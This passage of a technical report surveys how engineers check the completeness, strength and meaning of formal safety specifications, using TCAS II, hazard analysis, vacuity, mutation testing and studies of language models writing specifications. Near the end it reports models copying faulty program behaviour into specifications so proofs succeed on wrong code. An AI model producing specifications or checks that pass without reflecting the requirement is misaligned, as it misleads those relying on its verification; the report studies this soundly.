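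Heimdahl and Leveson wrote a tool that applied the coverage and disjointness tests to large parts of this specification. It checked one state at a time, which avoided the enormous number of combinations in a search through all the system's possible histories. According to Heitmeyer and colleagues, it detected errors that an extensive manual review had missed.

*Deterministic transitions* records one of the overlaps, in which the same conditions allowed the system to move from sensitivity level 4 to either level 2 or level 5. The sensitivity level determines how early TCAS II warns the pilots, and at level 2 the system does not recommend escape manoeuvres. Two manufacturers could have followed that version of the specification and built systems that protected an aircraft differently.

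A later analysis by model checking found the same overlap. Model checking explores the states a system can reach, so it can rule out some overlaps that never arise in operation, but it is harder to apply to a large specification. *Model Checking Large Software Specifications* (Chan, Anderson and colleagues, 1998) describes its use on a significant portion of a preliminary version of TCAS II. To keep the problem manageable, they had to replace the more complicated arithmetic with arbitrary choices.

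### Four million false alarms

The Irvine tool's main weakness was the number of false alarms it produced. *On the analysis needs when verifying state-based software requirements* attributes them to a simplification in the tool, which treated every statement in a table as independently true or false, regardless of what the statement meant.

If x and y are the altitudes of two aircraft, the statements "x − y is greater than 1,200" and "x is at most 1,200 + y" cannot both be true. A tool that treats them as unrelated statements, A and B, will report that both may hold at once. The same simplification can produce false gaps, where the tool reports a missing response to an impossible combination of facts.

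Czerny and Heimdahl, in *Automated Integrative Analysis of State-Based Requirements*, sort the causes of false alarms into four classes:

- simple contradictions between two statements, as in the example above;
- contradictions among three or more linear inequalities, such as i > j, j > k and i < k;
- contradictions that involve non-linear arithmetic;
- facts about the system's structure or its environment that are missing from the model.

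Better arithmetic removes most false alarms in the first two classes and some in the third. For the last class, somebody has to find the missing fact and add it.

Czerny and Heimdahl tried this on one of the most complex parts of TCAS II. When another aircraft is close, one transition downgrades it to ordinary traffic and a second upgrades it to a threat that calls for evasive action. Their first analysis reported over four million potential overlaps between the two conditions. They suspected that the analysis was missing information, and found that whenever a certain input indicated that the other aircraft was reporting its altitude, the part of the model that tracked altitude reports had to be in the state "Yes". The tool had also been combining that input with the states "Lost" and "No".

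With this fact added and some arithmetic reasoning switched on, the tool reported no overlaps. The researchers had stopped a theorem prover, a program that constructs proofs and handles arithmetic, after it ran for more than a day on the original conditions. Once they added the missing fact, it proved in 45 seconds that the conditions never overlapped.

The researchers also tested fourteen pairs of conditions from two other states. Five pairs passed immediately. For each of the other nine, the faster tool reported between 4 and 403 overlaps, which the theorem prover reduced to between 1 and 46. The remaining overlaps looked real when the researchers inspected them by hand, but the specification's maintainers disagreed. Under their reading of the language, none of the pairs overlapped, because a transition out of a higher-level state takes precedence over one out of a lower-level state.

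Two groups of experts read the same formal specification differently. A formal specification has a single meaning only among people who agree on the notation's rules, including those for precedence.

Only two of the A-7 analysis's 19 reports on condition tables were false alarms. This may be partly because SCR splits requirements into small tables with short conditions, while the TCAS II conditions refer to further conditions several levels deep. Heitmeyer and colleagues caution that differences between the two languages make a direct comparison difficult.

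Removing false alarms also carries a risk, because a false assumption about the environment can hide a gap just as it can hide a contradiction. If an engineer tells the checker that the robot's distance sensor always returns a number, the warning about "unknown" will disappear, even though the sensor can still fail.

### From hazards to requirements

A specification can be case-complete and still miss a danger that no variable represents. The robot's rules could cover every sensor reading without accounting for the load on its back. If the robot brakes hard with a tall stack of boxes, the boxes may fall on the person it has stopped for. Rule 1 covers this case and the robot follows it, but the prescribed response creates the hazard.

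Engineers look for such dangers through hazard analysis. Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from the losses people want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. The analysts then draw the system as control loops, in which a controller gives commands, actuators carry them out, and sensors report the result. The loops include people. Leveson and colleagues note that the main actuator in TCAS II is the pilot, who may respond late or ignore the advice.

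For every command in the diagram, the analysts ask how giving it or withholding it could be dangerous. STPA provides four prompts, much like those that the analysts of the dressing robot used. Applied to the warehouse robot's command to brake, they might produce the following:

| Prompt | Possible danger | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | A pallet hides someone who then steps into the aisle | Drive slowly enough to stop within the distance the sensors can see |
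| Giving the command causes harm | Hard braking throws a tall load forward | Limit the braking rate when the load is tall |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The controller reacts a second after detecting a person | Start braking within 0.5 s |
| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | The robot moves off while someone is bending down beside it | Stay stopped until the area around the robot has been clear for a set time |

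Finally, the analysts look for possible causes of each of these, such as a dirty sensor, a delayed message or a wrong belief about the load.

New requirements can conflict with old ones. Suppose a tall load is stable only if the robot brakes at no more than 0.5 m/s². At 1.5 m/s the robot would break Rule 1, as it does on a wet floor. To meet both requirements it must drive at no more than 0.75 m/s, which allows 0.5 s to react and 1.5 s to brake. The hazard analysis has therefore added a speed limit that was in neither of the robot's original rules.

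The four prompts cover a single command thoroughly, but the analysis can be no better than the diagram. If warehouse staff sometimes push the robot out of the way by hand and the diagram doesn't show this, the prompts won't lead analysts to consider it. The answers also depend on what the analysts know about loads, floors and people.

Leveson and her colleagues also drew up completeness criteria for control software, a checklist of questions that specifications often leave unanswered. What should the system do if an expected input never arrives? How old can a reading be before the system stops using it? What does the system assume about the world when it restarts?

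Such questions catch omissions that a coverage test misses. Suppose the robot's sensor goes silent instead of returning "unknown", and the controller keeps its last reading of 5 m. That is a valid number, so the robot drives, as the rules require. After two seconds at 1.5 m/s it has travelled 3 m, and a person who was 5 m away is now 2 m away. A limit on the age of readings makes silence a case that the rules can cover.

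### Unsafe scenarios that nobody knows about

A system can also be dangerous when every part works as designed. ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for road vehicles, deals with this problem under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It covers hazards caused by design limits, such as a camera that works poorly in low sun, and by reasonably foreseeable misuse.

The standard divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. For the warehouse robot, a person standing still on a dry floor is a known safe scenario, and a wet floor is a known unsafe one. Unknown unsafe scenarios can be identified only in hindsight. One might be a worker carrying a sheet of glass that the distance sensor fails to detect.

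Developers deal with known unsafe scenarios by changing the design or restricting the system's use, and then test whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They must search for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and driving in varied conditions, and then deal with any they find in the same way. The standard requires them to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low, not to prove that they have found every unsafe scenario. To make that argument, they have to estimate failures that nobody has yet seen, which is a separate problem.

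Burton proposed in 2026 that causal models could support stronger claims of completeness, although he holds that some uncertainty remains. A causal model, a diagram with arrows from causes to their effects, can sometimes replace a long list of scenarios with a shorter argument. For example, water, oil, dust and worn tyres lengthen a robot's stopping distance by reducing its grip on the floor. If engineers can show that the floor affects braking only through grip, a rule that bases the robot's speed on measured grip also covers spilt substances that nobody thought to list.

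The argument depends on the engineers having drawn every relevant arrow. A slope would lengthen the stopping distance even with perfect grip, yet if their model left out slopes, they would have no reason to worry about ramps. They would have fewer things to list, but would still have to check for omissions.

### Asking a language model for the requirements

A language model can draft requirements from a description of a robot's task far faster than analysts can. Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*, measured how many requirements a model would miss. They wrote 71 reference requirements by hand from descriptions of three robot tasks: delivering coffee, transporting objects under a user's guidance, and working in a factory. They tested only one model, gemini-3.1-pro-preview, and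 for each task showed it the reference lists for the other two as examples.

The model produced 55 requirements, which together captured 43 of the 71 (60.6 per cent). It missed 6 of 19 requirements for coffee delivery, 15 of 26 for guided transport and 7 of 26 for the factory.

The paper's summary gives a higher figure, 81.8 per cent, which is the share of the requirements the model produced that at least partly matched the reference list. That figure measures relevance. The lower figure is the relevant one for completeness, but even it overstates completeness because it counts partial matches.

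The model usually captured the main sequence of a task, such as where the robot goes and what it carries. It often omitted conditions that prevent endless loops, guarantees that the task will finish, and ways of detecting failure. For guided transport, it also omitted basic changes of state and physical limits such as battery charge and human fatigue, although it captured such limits in the other two tasks. Several of these omissions concern what happens when a task goes wrong, where a safety specification most needs to be complete.

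The model also added requirements that were not in the descriptions, such as a safe following distance for guided transport. Tagliaferro and colleagues treat these as errors, which makes sense if the aim is to formalise a given text. In a hazard analysis, though, a plausible requirement missing from the text could be useful if a person reviews it.

These figures come from three tasks and a single model. A language model also decided which requirements matched, and the researchers report using the same model for all their evaluations. The researchers wrote the reference list from the same descriptions, so a hazard missing from a description could be missing from both lists. Recovering all 71 requirements would therefore have shown that the model agreed with the researchers, but not that it had found every hazard.

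Formalisation can also lose requirements. The researchers classified only 52 of the 71 as verifiable on their formal model, which could not represent physical damage, for example. A team that kept only the formulas would have dropped 19 requirements it already knew about. Those need another kind of check, such as a test or an inspection.

### Whether anyone can claim completeness

There is a good case that nobody can ever claim hazard completeness. The physical world has no final list of dangers, people find new ways to use machines, and accidents regularly reveal hazards that careful analysts missed. Leveson and colleagues argue that eliminating near misses between aircraft is a legitimate goal for TCAS II but cannot be a requirement, because no system can achieve it. Addressing every possible hazard is a goal in the same sense.

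Engineers can still make a narrower claim, relative to a stated hazard analysis and a stated operational design domain, the conditions under which a system is designed to operate:

For every hazard in analysis H that can arise within domain D, some requirement addresses that hazard.

For the warehouse robot, D might be dry, level floors with trained adult staff on foot and no forklifts. H would be a dated document that names the hazards and the people who looked for them. A reviewer can go line by line through H and look for the requirement that matches each hazard. This tracing is also much of what completeness means in DO-178C, the main standard for aviation software.

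Even a poor analysis could satisfy this claim by listing three hazards and three matching requirements. The engineers therefore also have to defend the claim that H contains the hazards that matter in D, which they cannot do by proof. They can explain which method they used, whether people who work in the aisles took part, and how the list compares with accident records for similar robots. They can also report whether they found more hazards when they kept looking. The list is not ready if each week of warehouse trials still adds a hazard.

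Stating H and D also makes the claim refutable. If a load falls on someone in a dry aisle and H omits falling loads, the analysis was incomplete. If the robot slides into someone on a wet floor, the claim about D may still be true, and investigators should find out how the robot came to operate there.

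## Strength: whether the properties constrain the system enough

Engineers can write a requirement for every hazard on their list, prove that the system meets each one, and still know very little about how it behaves. Suppose the warehouse robot has a solo mode for aisles closed to staff and a shared mode for aisles where people work. In shared mode it must obey a simplified version of Rule 1:

always ((shared and near) → within 2 s stopped)

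A model checker proves that the robot's model obeys this rule. But the engineer who built the model had fixed the mode switch at "solo" to speed up an early run and forgotten to release it, so the modelled robot never enters shared mode. An "if … then" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so the rule holds no matter how the robot would behave near a person. With this model, the checker would also prove that the robot speeds up whenever a person comes near it in shared mode.

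A property that holds trivially in this way is vacuous. The real robot does enter shared mode, and the proof gives no information about how the robot behaves in that mode.

### How to detect vacuity

Researchers call a property that the system satisfies vacuous in one of its parts if the system would still satisfy it whatever formula replaced that part. Formally, let φ be the property, ψ the part, and φ[ψ ← x] the property with x in place of ψ. Then φ is vacuous in ψ if the system satisfies φ[ψ ← x] for every formula x.

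No tool could try every x. If ψ occurs only once, though, a single replacement is enough, because either "true" or "false" makes the property harder to satisfy than any other x would. For something the system must do, that replacement is "false". For a triggering condition, it is "true". The check then takes four steps:

1. Prove the original property.
2. Choose a part and put the harder replacement in its place.
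3. Run the proof again. If it still succeeds, the property is vacuous in that part. If it fails, the counterexample is a run of the system in which the part matters.
4. Repeat this for the other parts.

For the robot, replacing "within 2 s stopped" with "false" gives:

always ((shared and near) → false)

This means nobody is ever near the robot in shared mode. The model checker proves this too, so the engineers learn that the triggering condition never occurs. Once they release the mode switch, the second proof fails, and the model checker returns a run in which a person approaches the robot in shared mode. The engineers can then check whether that run resembles anything that happens in the warehouse.

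Beer and colleagues introduced vacuity detection after noticing that conditional properties could pass because their conditions never held. They reported that in first runs of hardware verification at IBM, "typically 20% of formulas are found to be trivially valid", and that every such result pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or its environment (quoted in Hill, 2026, *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*). The figure describes first attempts at one company, so it may not hold for robots or for specifications that engineers have already corrected.

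Ben-David, Copty and colleagues (2015) later noted in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers do not regard every vacuity as a problem. For example, if the robot parks whenever it is in shared mode, the rule can still be proved after "near" is replaced with "true". The rule is therefore vacuous in "near", but the robot is merely more cautious than the rule requires. Ben-David and colleagues therefore look for a narrower fault, in which the triggering condition, which may be a sequence of events, never occurs. In their experience, this always indicates a problem in the model, the environment or the property, and checking for it adds very little to the running time.

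The fault can be hard to spot by reading. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks*, part of the manual for a tool that verifies programs handling money on a blockchain, gives an example. A rule is meant to check that if someone deposits money and then transfers it to a person with an empty account, the recipient's balance is positive. The rule uses the same attached payment for both operations. The deposit fails if the payment is zero, and the transfer fails if it is not, so no run reaches the balance check.

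### Changing the system instead of the rule

A property can pass every vacuity check and still be too weak. Suppose the engineers release the mode switch but copy the wrong time limit into the rule, using the ten seconds from the fire-alarm rule:

always ((shared and near) → within 10 s stopped)

People come near the robot in shared mode, and the robot stops for them, so the rule is not vacuous. To test whether the rule is strong enough, the engineers can deliberately add faults to the robot's software and see whether the proof fails.

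The engineers add a delay of 3 s before the braking command. The robot drives for 3.5 s after its sensors detect a person, covers 5.25 m in that time, and needs another 1.125 m to brake. It stops after 5.0 s and 6.375 m. It hits a person standing 2 m away after 1.3 s, while still travelling at full speed. The ten-second rule still holds, so the engineers know that it is too weak. The proof fails with the intended limit of two seconds.

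Programmers have long used this technique, called mutation testing, to judge their tests. The altered program is a mutant. If a test fails on it, the test has "killed" the mutant, and if every test passes, the mutant has survived. For a formal specification, a prover takes the place of the tests. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the properties kill:

mutation score = killed ÷ (killed + survived)

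This formula leaves out mutants that do not compile and mutants for which the prover runs out of time. Counting them as killed would make a specification look stronger than it is. Hill made this kind of mistake while deleting a checking program's rejection statements one at a time to see whether any test would detect the change. One of his measuring tools counted any error exit as a correct rejection. He records seven times when his tools reported success while measuring nothing, including one perfect score.

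Kupferman's survey *Sanity checks in formal verification* treats vacuity and coverage as essentially the same check, because both repeat the verification after a small change, made to the specification for vacuity and to the system for coverage. A part of the system is covered if some change to it would make the proof fail.

Todorov, Taha and Boulanger, in *Specification quality metrics based on mutation and inductive incremental model checking*, show how the score rises as properties become stronger. Their example program takes two numbers and outputs the first if it is positive or the second is negative. Otherwise it outputs the second. They made 22 mutants, for instance by reversing a comparison or swapping the two outputs, and added properties one at a time.

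| Property added | Mutants killed so far, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| The output is one of the two inputs | 5 |
| If the first input is positive, the output is the first | 14 |
| If the second input is negative, the output is the first | 16 |
| In every other case, the output is the second | 22 |

The last three properties determine the output for every input. To kill every mutant, the researchers had to write a specification as detailed as the program. That is reasonable for a short calculation, but a safety specification usually leaves many details to the designers. A score below 100 per cent therefore does not by itself show a fault in the specification.

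### Which parts of the system a proof needs

Mutation can be slow, because every mutant needs a new proof. *Proof-based coverage metrics for formal verification* (2017) proposes a faster measure, which records the parts of the model needed to prove the properties. Many provers assume that a property is false and derive a contradiction from that assumption and the model's statements. They can then report an unsatisfiable core, which is a set of statements that is enough for the contradiction. The rest of the model could change without affecting that proof.

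For a property that must hold at all times, researchers use an inductive validity core, which is a set of statements from the model that is enough to prove the property, but not if any statement is removed. One property can have several cores. Suppose the robot has two sensors, each of which detects every person who comes near, and it brakes if either sensor detects someone. The braking statement and the statement about either one of the sensors are enough to prove that the robot brakes for everyone who comes near, so this property has two cores.

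Both sensors count as covered if a part needs to appear in at least one of these cores, but only the braking statement does if a part must appear in every core. Deleting one statement at a time and repeating the proof gives the stricter result, because the proof still succeeds when either sensor's statement is deleted. An engineer who relied on the stricter measure alone might conclude that both sensors were unnecessary, although the designers had fitted two in case one failed.

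Tomb and Joshi (2025), in *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, built proof-based coverage into Dafny, a programming language in which programmers write specifications alongside the code and a verifier tries to prove that the code meets them. An uncovered item can mean different things:

- If a proof did not need the claim it was supposed to establish, the claim holds vacuously.
- If no proof needed an assumption, the programmer can remove it.
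- If no proof needed a statement in the program, either the specification does not constrain that statement or the program never reaches it.

In one example, a search function is specified to return a position strictly between two given positions. The program calls it with positions 0 and 1, which have no whole number between them, so the specification is contradictory for that call. Dafny used this contradiction to prove that a list containing only 42 and 43 also contained 45. With coverage switched on, Dafny warned that the proof relied on contradictory assumptions.

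Tomb and Joshi ran the analysis on four collections of Dafny code, including two Amazon encryption libraries. Total proof time rose by 20 to 73 per cent, mostly because of a few difficult proofs, while the median rose by at most 6 per cent. The analysis produced 707 warnings, about three-quarters of which were about assumptions or intermediate steps that the proofs did not need. The most serious finding was a contradiction in Dafny's background axioms, which caused 69 warnings in one library. Dafny's developers have since fixed it. An older method, which tries to prove "false" at many points in a program, produced 2,897 warnings on a collection where this analysis produced 78.

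Proof-based coverage can overstate how much of a program the specification constrains. An unsatisfiable core may contain statements that aren't needed to prove the property. A proof may also need a statement without depending on all its details. For example, a proof that a robot stops within ten seconds needs the braking command, so the command counts as covered, even though the proof would still succeed if the command came three seconds late.

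Todorov and colleagues found that the two measures differed widely for a car's cruise control, which had 1,250 lines in the language they analysed. Proving the safety properties required every line, yet those properties killed only 39 per cent of the mutants. Some surviving mutants revealed branches of the program that no property constrained. The researchers concluded that the properties needed strengthening to kill the other 61 per cent, although some of those mutants may have behaved exactly like the original program.

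Their results also weaken the argument that mutation is too slow. They let the prover reuse its work and ran mutants in parallel. In 64 per cent of cases across 22 benchmark files, running the full set of mutations took no longer than computing a core.

### A large trial on verified programs

*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) reports a much larger trial. The tool makes 40 kinds of change to Dafny programs. Thirty are adapted from mutation tools for other languages, and the other ten are derived from corrections that programmers had made to real Dafny code. The tool produced 118,458 mutants from 794 programs that Dafny had already verified.

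On average, a program's specification killed 82 per cent of its mutants, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. The middle half of the programs scored between 76 and 96 per cent. Pooling all the mutants gives a lower score, about 72 per cent, because programs with many mutants tended to do worse. About half of the 2,747 methods and functions had little specification to test because they had no postcondition (a statement of what must be true when a method finishes).

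The researchers then investigated why mutants had survived. They chose 24 files at random and examined all 284 survivors in methods that had postconditions, which took one person eight hours.

| What the researchers concluded | Surviving mutants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The mutant behaves exactly like the original program | 157 | 55% |
| The mutant reveals a weak specification | 77 | 27% |
| Unclear | 50 | 18% |

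The 77 revealing mutants came from only five weak specifications. Three of these had the same fault. One method, for example, should return every element common to two lists. Its specification requires each returned element to be in both lists but does not require the method to return all of them, so a method that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Another method should insert a value into a sorted tree. Its specification requires the result to be a valid tree, and a method that inserts nothing satisfies that.

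Five weaknesses in 1,205 lines is a high rate for programs that had passed a verifier. The rate may not apply to safety-critical software, because the collection includes beginners' exercises and language models wrote four of the five weak programs. Other researchers had already found three of the five weaknesses, which is some evidence that the method detects real faults.

### Properties that depend on the code they check

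A property may also be weak because its terms are defined by the software it is supposed to check. Suppose "near" in the robot's rule is a variable that the controller calculates, and a programmer changes its threshold from 2 m to 0.5 m. The robot now starts braking only when a person is half a metre away, too late to avoid hitting them. It still stops within two seconds of the variable becoming true, so the original two-second rule holds. To catch the fault, the engineers have to define "near" by the person's actual position in the model.

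In *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, Canedo (2026) measured this problem in tests of an air traffic control simulator. One test checked the width of a holding pattern, the oval that an aircraft flies while it waits to land. Reducing a speed in the simulator from 230 to 200 knots made the turning radius 24 per cent smaller, outside the test's tolerance of 6 per cent. The test still passed because it calculated the expected width with the simulator's own function at the same wrong speed. When Canedo based the expected width on published flight procedures instead, the test caught 8 more of 46 mutants (copies of the program with deliberate faults).

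Vacuity checks miss this fault, since replacing either side of the comparison with "false" makes the property fail. Coverage measures that trace which code influences a result miss it too, because the faulty code influences both sides. Mutation exposes it only if someone works out why the mutants survived. Canedo's evidence comes from tests of one system that he wrote himself, so it does not show how common the fault is in formal specifications.

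### Judging the survivors

More than half of the survivors that Amaral and colleagues examined were equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original program. For example, if an engineer changes "brake if the speed is above zero" to "brake if the speed is zero or above", the only difference is that the robot also brakes while standing still. No property about the robot's movement could or should kill this mutant. Tools can recognise some equivalent mutants, but no algorithm can recognise all of them, so people have to examine the rest.

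People also have to decide whether a real difference in behavior matters. A mutant that changes how fast the robot's warning light flashes may survive because the engineers deliberately left the rate open. Adding a property just to kill it would raise the mutation score and restrict later designs without improving safety.

Engineers who strengthen a specification by looking at the code can copy the code's mistakes into it. Suppose the requirement is that the robot brake for people within 2 m, but the controller wrongly brakes only within 1 m, and a mutant that reduces this to 0.5 m still satisfies the specification. Adding a property that requires braking within 1 m would rule out the mutant, but it would also make the controller's original error part of the specification. The new property has to come from the requirement.

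All these methods start from an existing model or program. Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi write in *Coverage Metrics for Formal Verification* that the question remaining after a proof is whether the specification covers all the behaviours of the system. These methods cannot check behaviour that the model leaves out. If the robot's model and properties both omit the load on its back, no mutant will make a load fall, even if the properties kill every mutant of the braking software.

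## Semantic correctness: whether the formula says what people meant

A formula is semantically correct if it allows exactly the behaviours its writers intended. Mutation testing does not check this, because it compares a specification with a program, and a specification can kill every mutant and still require something nobody wanted. A small mistake in translating English into logic, such as a misplaced "always", is enough to make a formula semantically incorrect. The formula is still well-formed, and a prover can still show that a robot satisfies it.

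### Too permissive and too strict

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, give a definition that works for a formula from any author. Write ⟦φ⟧ for the set of behaviours that a formula φ allows, and ⟦η⟧ for the set that people had in mind when they wrote the English requirement η. The formula is correct if the two sets are equal:

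⟦φ⟧ = ⟦η⟧

A formula can miss this in two ways, and it can miss it in both at once:

- It is too permissive if it allows a behaviour that people did not intend.
- It is too strict if it forbids a behaviour that people wanted to allow.

Dai and colleagues use terms from logic for these errors, calling a formula "unsound" if it is too permissive and "incomplete" if it is too strict. "Incomplete" here does not refer to missing cases or hazards.

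Engineers usually notice when a rule is too strict, because the proof fails on a design they believe is good or the robot keeps stopping when it doesn't need to. They are less likely to notice when a rule is too permissive, because the proof succeeds and they have no reason to check the rule again.

No program can check the equation on its own, because only people know ⟦η⟧. A program can compare a formula with another formula, or with examples that somebody has marked as right or wrong. People do not have the whole set in mind, though. They can usually say whether they want a particular behaviour, but often they consider it only when someone asks.

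### The robot that stops and creeps

Rule 1 says that when a person is within 2 m, the warehouse robot must stop within 2 s and stay stopped until the person leaves. An engineer in a hurry might write the following, which is also the form of the simplified rule in the vacuity example:

Momentary stop: always (near → within 2 s stopped)

Suppose a person stands still 2 m from the robot. The robot brakes to a halt in 2 s, 12.5 cm short of the person. It then repeatedly waits for 1 s and creeps forward at 10 cm per second for 1 s. The formula allows this because the robot is always stationary at some point in the next two seconds, which is all the formula requires. The robot touches the person on its second creep, a little over five seconds after detecting them.

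The version from the start of the report rejects this behaviour:

Stop and wait: always (near → within 2 s (stopped unless not near))

Here the robot must, within 2 s, reach a moment from which it stays stopped until the person is no longer near. The creeping robot never does this while the person stands there, because each of its stops ends after one second. In the waiting version, "within 2 s" applies to the start of a period of standing still, rather than to a single instant as in the momentary version.

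An engineer who noticed the creeping might overcorrect:

Permanent stop: always (near → within 2 s always stopped)

This forbids creeping, but it also forbids the robot to move ever again after it first meets somebody.

| Behaviour | Do people want it? | Momentary stop | Stop and wait | Permanent stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot stops in 2 s, waits until the person leaves, then drives on | Yes | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
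| The robot stops for 1 s, creeps for 1 s and repeats while the person stays | No | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| The person steps away after half a second and the robot drives on without stopping | The English leaves this open | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |

If people want the robot to finish stopping once it has detected someone, the stop-and-wait formula is too permissive. If they are content for it to drive on, the momentary-stop formula is both too strict and too permissive. Somebody has to decide which behavior is wanted, because it can't be derived from the logic.

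Specialists can make the same kind of mistake. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces signal temporal logic, a temporal logic for measured quantities, with a requirement for an automatic gearbox: whenever the car is faster than 45 m/s, the engine speed "should remain below 2700 rpm within four seconds". The paper's formula requires only that it be below 2,700 rpm at some moment between one and four seconds later. An engine that drops below the limit for an instant and then speeds up again satisfies the formula. The English is unclear, but "remain" suggests that the engine speed should stay below the limit for longer than an instant.

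### How well people judge formulas

The obvious check is to have somebody read the formula. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well this works with 62 adults, most of whom had no background in formal methods. The participants judged specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which the blue team must fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red players.

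Each participant first got an introduction to the rules and the notation, with practice questions, and then judged 30 cases. A case consisted of a starting position and a specification in signal temporal logic that constrained blue's movements. The participants had to say whether every plan that obeyed the specification would win. They could choose between three answers:

- The specification is valid.
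- It is invalid because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid because a plan can satisfy it and still lose.

Participants were right in 45 per cent of cases on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Picking one of the three answers at random would score about 33 per cent. But half of the specifications were valid, so a participant who approved all of them unread could expect to score 50 per cent.

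Participants approved valid specifications more often than they rejected them, but they did the same with specifications that allowed blue to lose. Both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped once they found one winning plan, without considering the other plans that the specification allowed. A reader could approve the momentary-stop formula in the same way, by picturing a robot that stops and waits and finding, correctly, that the formula allows it.

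Participants' self-reported familiarity with formal methods was only weakly correlated with higher scores (rank correlation 0.28), and the experiment did not directly measure the effect of training. The 13 most familiar participants were very confident in their answers, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu and colleagues also report that in Vinter's earlier experiments with people trained in the specification language Z, years of experience best predicted accuracy, while short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly.

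Each case showed participants the raw formula, an indented English version or a decision tree. Participants preferred the English, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats, so unfamiliar symbols were not the main obstacle.

The 45 per cent score does not measure how well an experienced safety engineer would do on a familiar machine. The game was new to everyone, and participants had to reason about all possible plans, which is harder than reading a formula for its meaning. Still, the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that people can check such formulas by eye. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims about temporal logic, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

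They propose several remedies, which their experiment did not test. Reviewers could choose the valid specification from several candidates, so they aren't tempted to approve the only one offered. Tools could show examples of the behaviour a formula allows, or rewrite the formula in an equivalent form that is easier to read. Training could teach reviewers to look for ways of breaking rules, as auditors learn to do.

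### Language models and the gap between syntax and meaning

Language models can now write large numbers of specifications, but they can omit a requirement or translate it into a syntactically valid formula with the wrong meaning. Three studies published in 2026 measured syntactic validity and, separately, applied some test of meaning.

*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 language models on writing specifications in TLA+, a language that companies such as Amazon use for distributed systems. Each model received the English comments from 26 existing specifications and had to reconstruct the formal part. A parser checked the syntax, and a model checker then tried to analyse the specifications that parsed. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't cover newer ones.

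*LTLGuard* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models, of 4 to 14 billion parameters, which engineers can run on their own computers. The models translated 70 English sentences into temporal logic, and a formula counted as correct if it was logically equivalent to a reference formula. The LTLGuard tool shows the model similar sentences with their formulas, blocks words that would break the grammar, and returns the parser's error messages.

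Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) posed a harder problem in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* They gave GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro, all with thinking mode off, the English requirement and a C program from a programming contest. In 903 cases the program was wrong, and the researchers did not tell the models. An attempt to prove that such a program meets a faithful specification should fail.

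| Model and task | Valid syntax | Passed the test of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 25 open models writing TLA+, with the only prompt that produced any passes (Bisharat and colleagues) | 24.9% | 8.6% |
| GPT-5 writing TLA+, with a simpler prompt (Bisharat and colleagues) | 100% | 26.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B with all of LTLGuard's aids (Andresel and colleagues) | 98.5% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.5 with incorrect C programs (Wang and colleagues) | 80.5% | 26.0% |

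In every row, the models produced valid syntax much more often than they passed the test of meaning. The rows can't be used to rank the models, because the tests are so different. The TLA+ test is the loosest, because a specification passes if the model checker can run it and finds no violation, so a specification of the wrong system could pass. A correct specification could also fail. About nine in ten of the model-checking failures behind the 8.6 per cent came from configuration settings that the checker could not use, so those failures are weak evidence that the specifications had the wrong meaning.

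Better tooling only partly closes the gap between what a formula means and what people intended. With Mistral-7B, one of the weaker models, LTLGuard raised the share of formulas with valid syntax from 10.0 to 92.8 per cent, but the share with the correct meaning only from 7.1 to 38.5 per cent. A grammar can rule out malformed formulas, but it can't determine which well-formed formula matches the intended meaning.

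Some of the apparent errors were reasonable readings of ambiguous English. For "The system shall eventually reach a safe state", the reference formula required the system to keep returning to a safe state forever, while the model's formula required it to reach one at least once. Another example was "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually." If a and b mean that two sensors are working, and c means that the robot stops, this could require the robot to stop when either sensor fails or only when both fail. LTLGuard produced the "either" reading when its stored examples included a near-copy of the sentence with that formula, and the "both" reading when they did not, so whoever compiled the examples had unknowingly decided when the robot must stop.

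In the experiment with incorrect programs, each of the three models produced a faithful specification for about a quarter of the 903 programs. The proof failed for 694 of GPT-5.5's specifications, as it should, but Wang and colleagues classed only 235 of them as faithful. Many of the others failed for an irrelevant reason. They could not classify 303, so the true number of faithful specifications may be higher. They classified the specifications using up to 40 test cases per program, and the results agreed only moderately with the judgement of people who examined a sample.

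The dangerous outcome is a proof that succeeds on a wrong program. This happened in 185 of the 2,709 attempts by the three models. In 74 of them, the specification was too weak to expose the mistake. In the other 111, the model copied the program's faulty behaviour into the specification as a requirement, much as an engineer can copy a controller's error into a new property. Giving the prover's feedback to the model helped overall, but not reliably, since a failed proof may mean that the specification is right and the program wrong. GPT-5.5 produced slightly fewer good specifications with these rounds of repair than without them.

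Hiding the program from the models would prevent such copying, but fewer proofs would succeed. On 500 correct programs, the three models' specifications led to a complete proof in 22.7 per cent of cases when the models saw only the code, and in 9.3 per cent when they saw only the requirement and the program's inputs and outputs. Proofs need details, such as loop conditions, that come from the code. One solution is to write the statement of what the program must achieve from the requirement alone, then keep it unchanged when the model sees the code to add the proof steps.

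None of these tasks was a safety rule for a robot, and the figures belong to the models and prompts that the researchers tried.

### Distinguishing examples

People find it easier to judge a behaviour than a formula. Given two candidate formulas φ and ψ, a solver can search for a behaviour that one allows and the other forbids:

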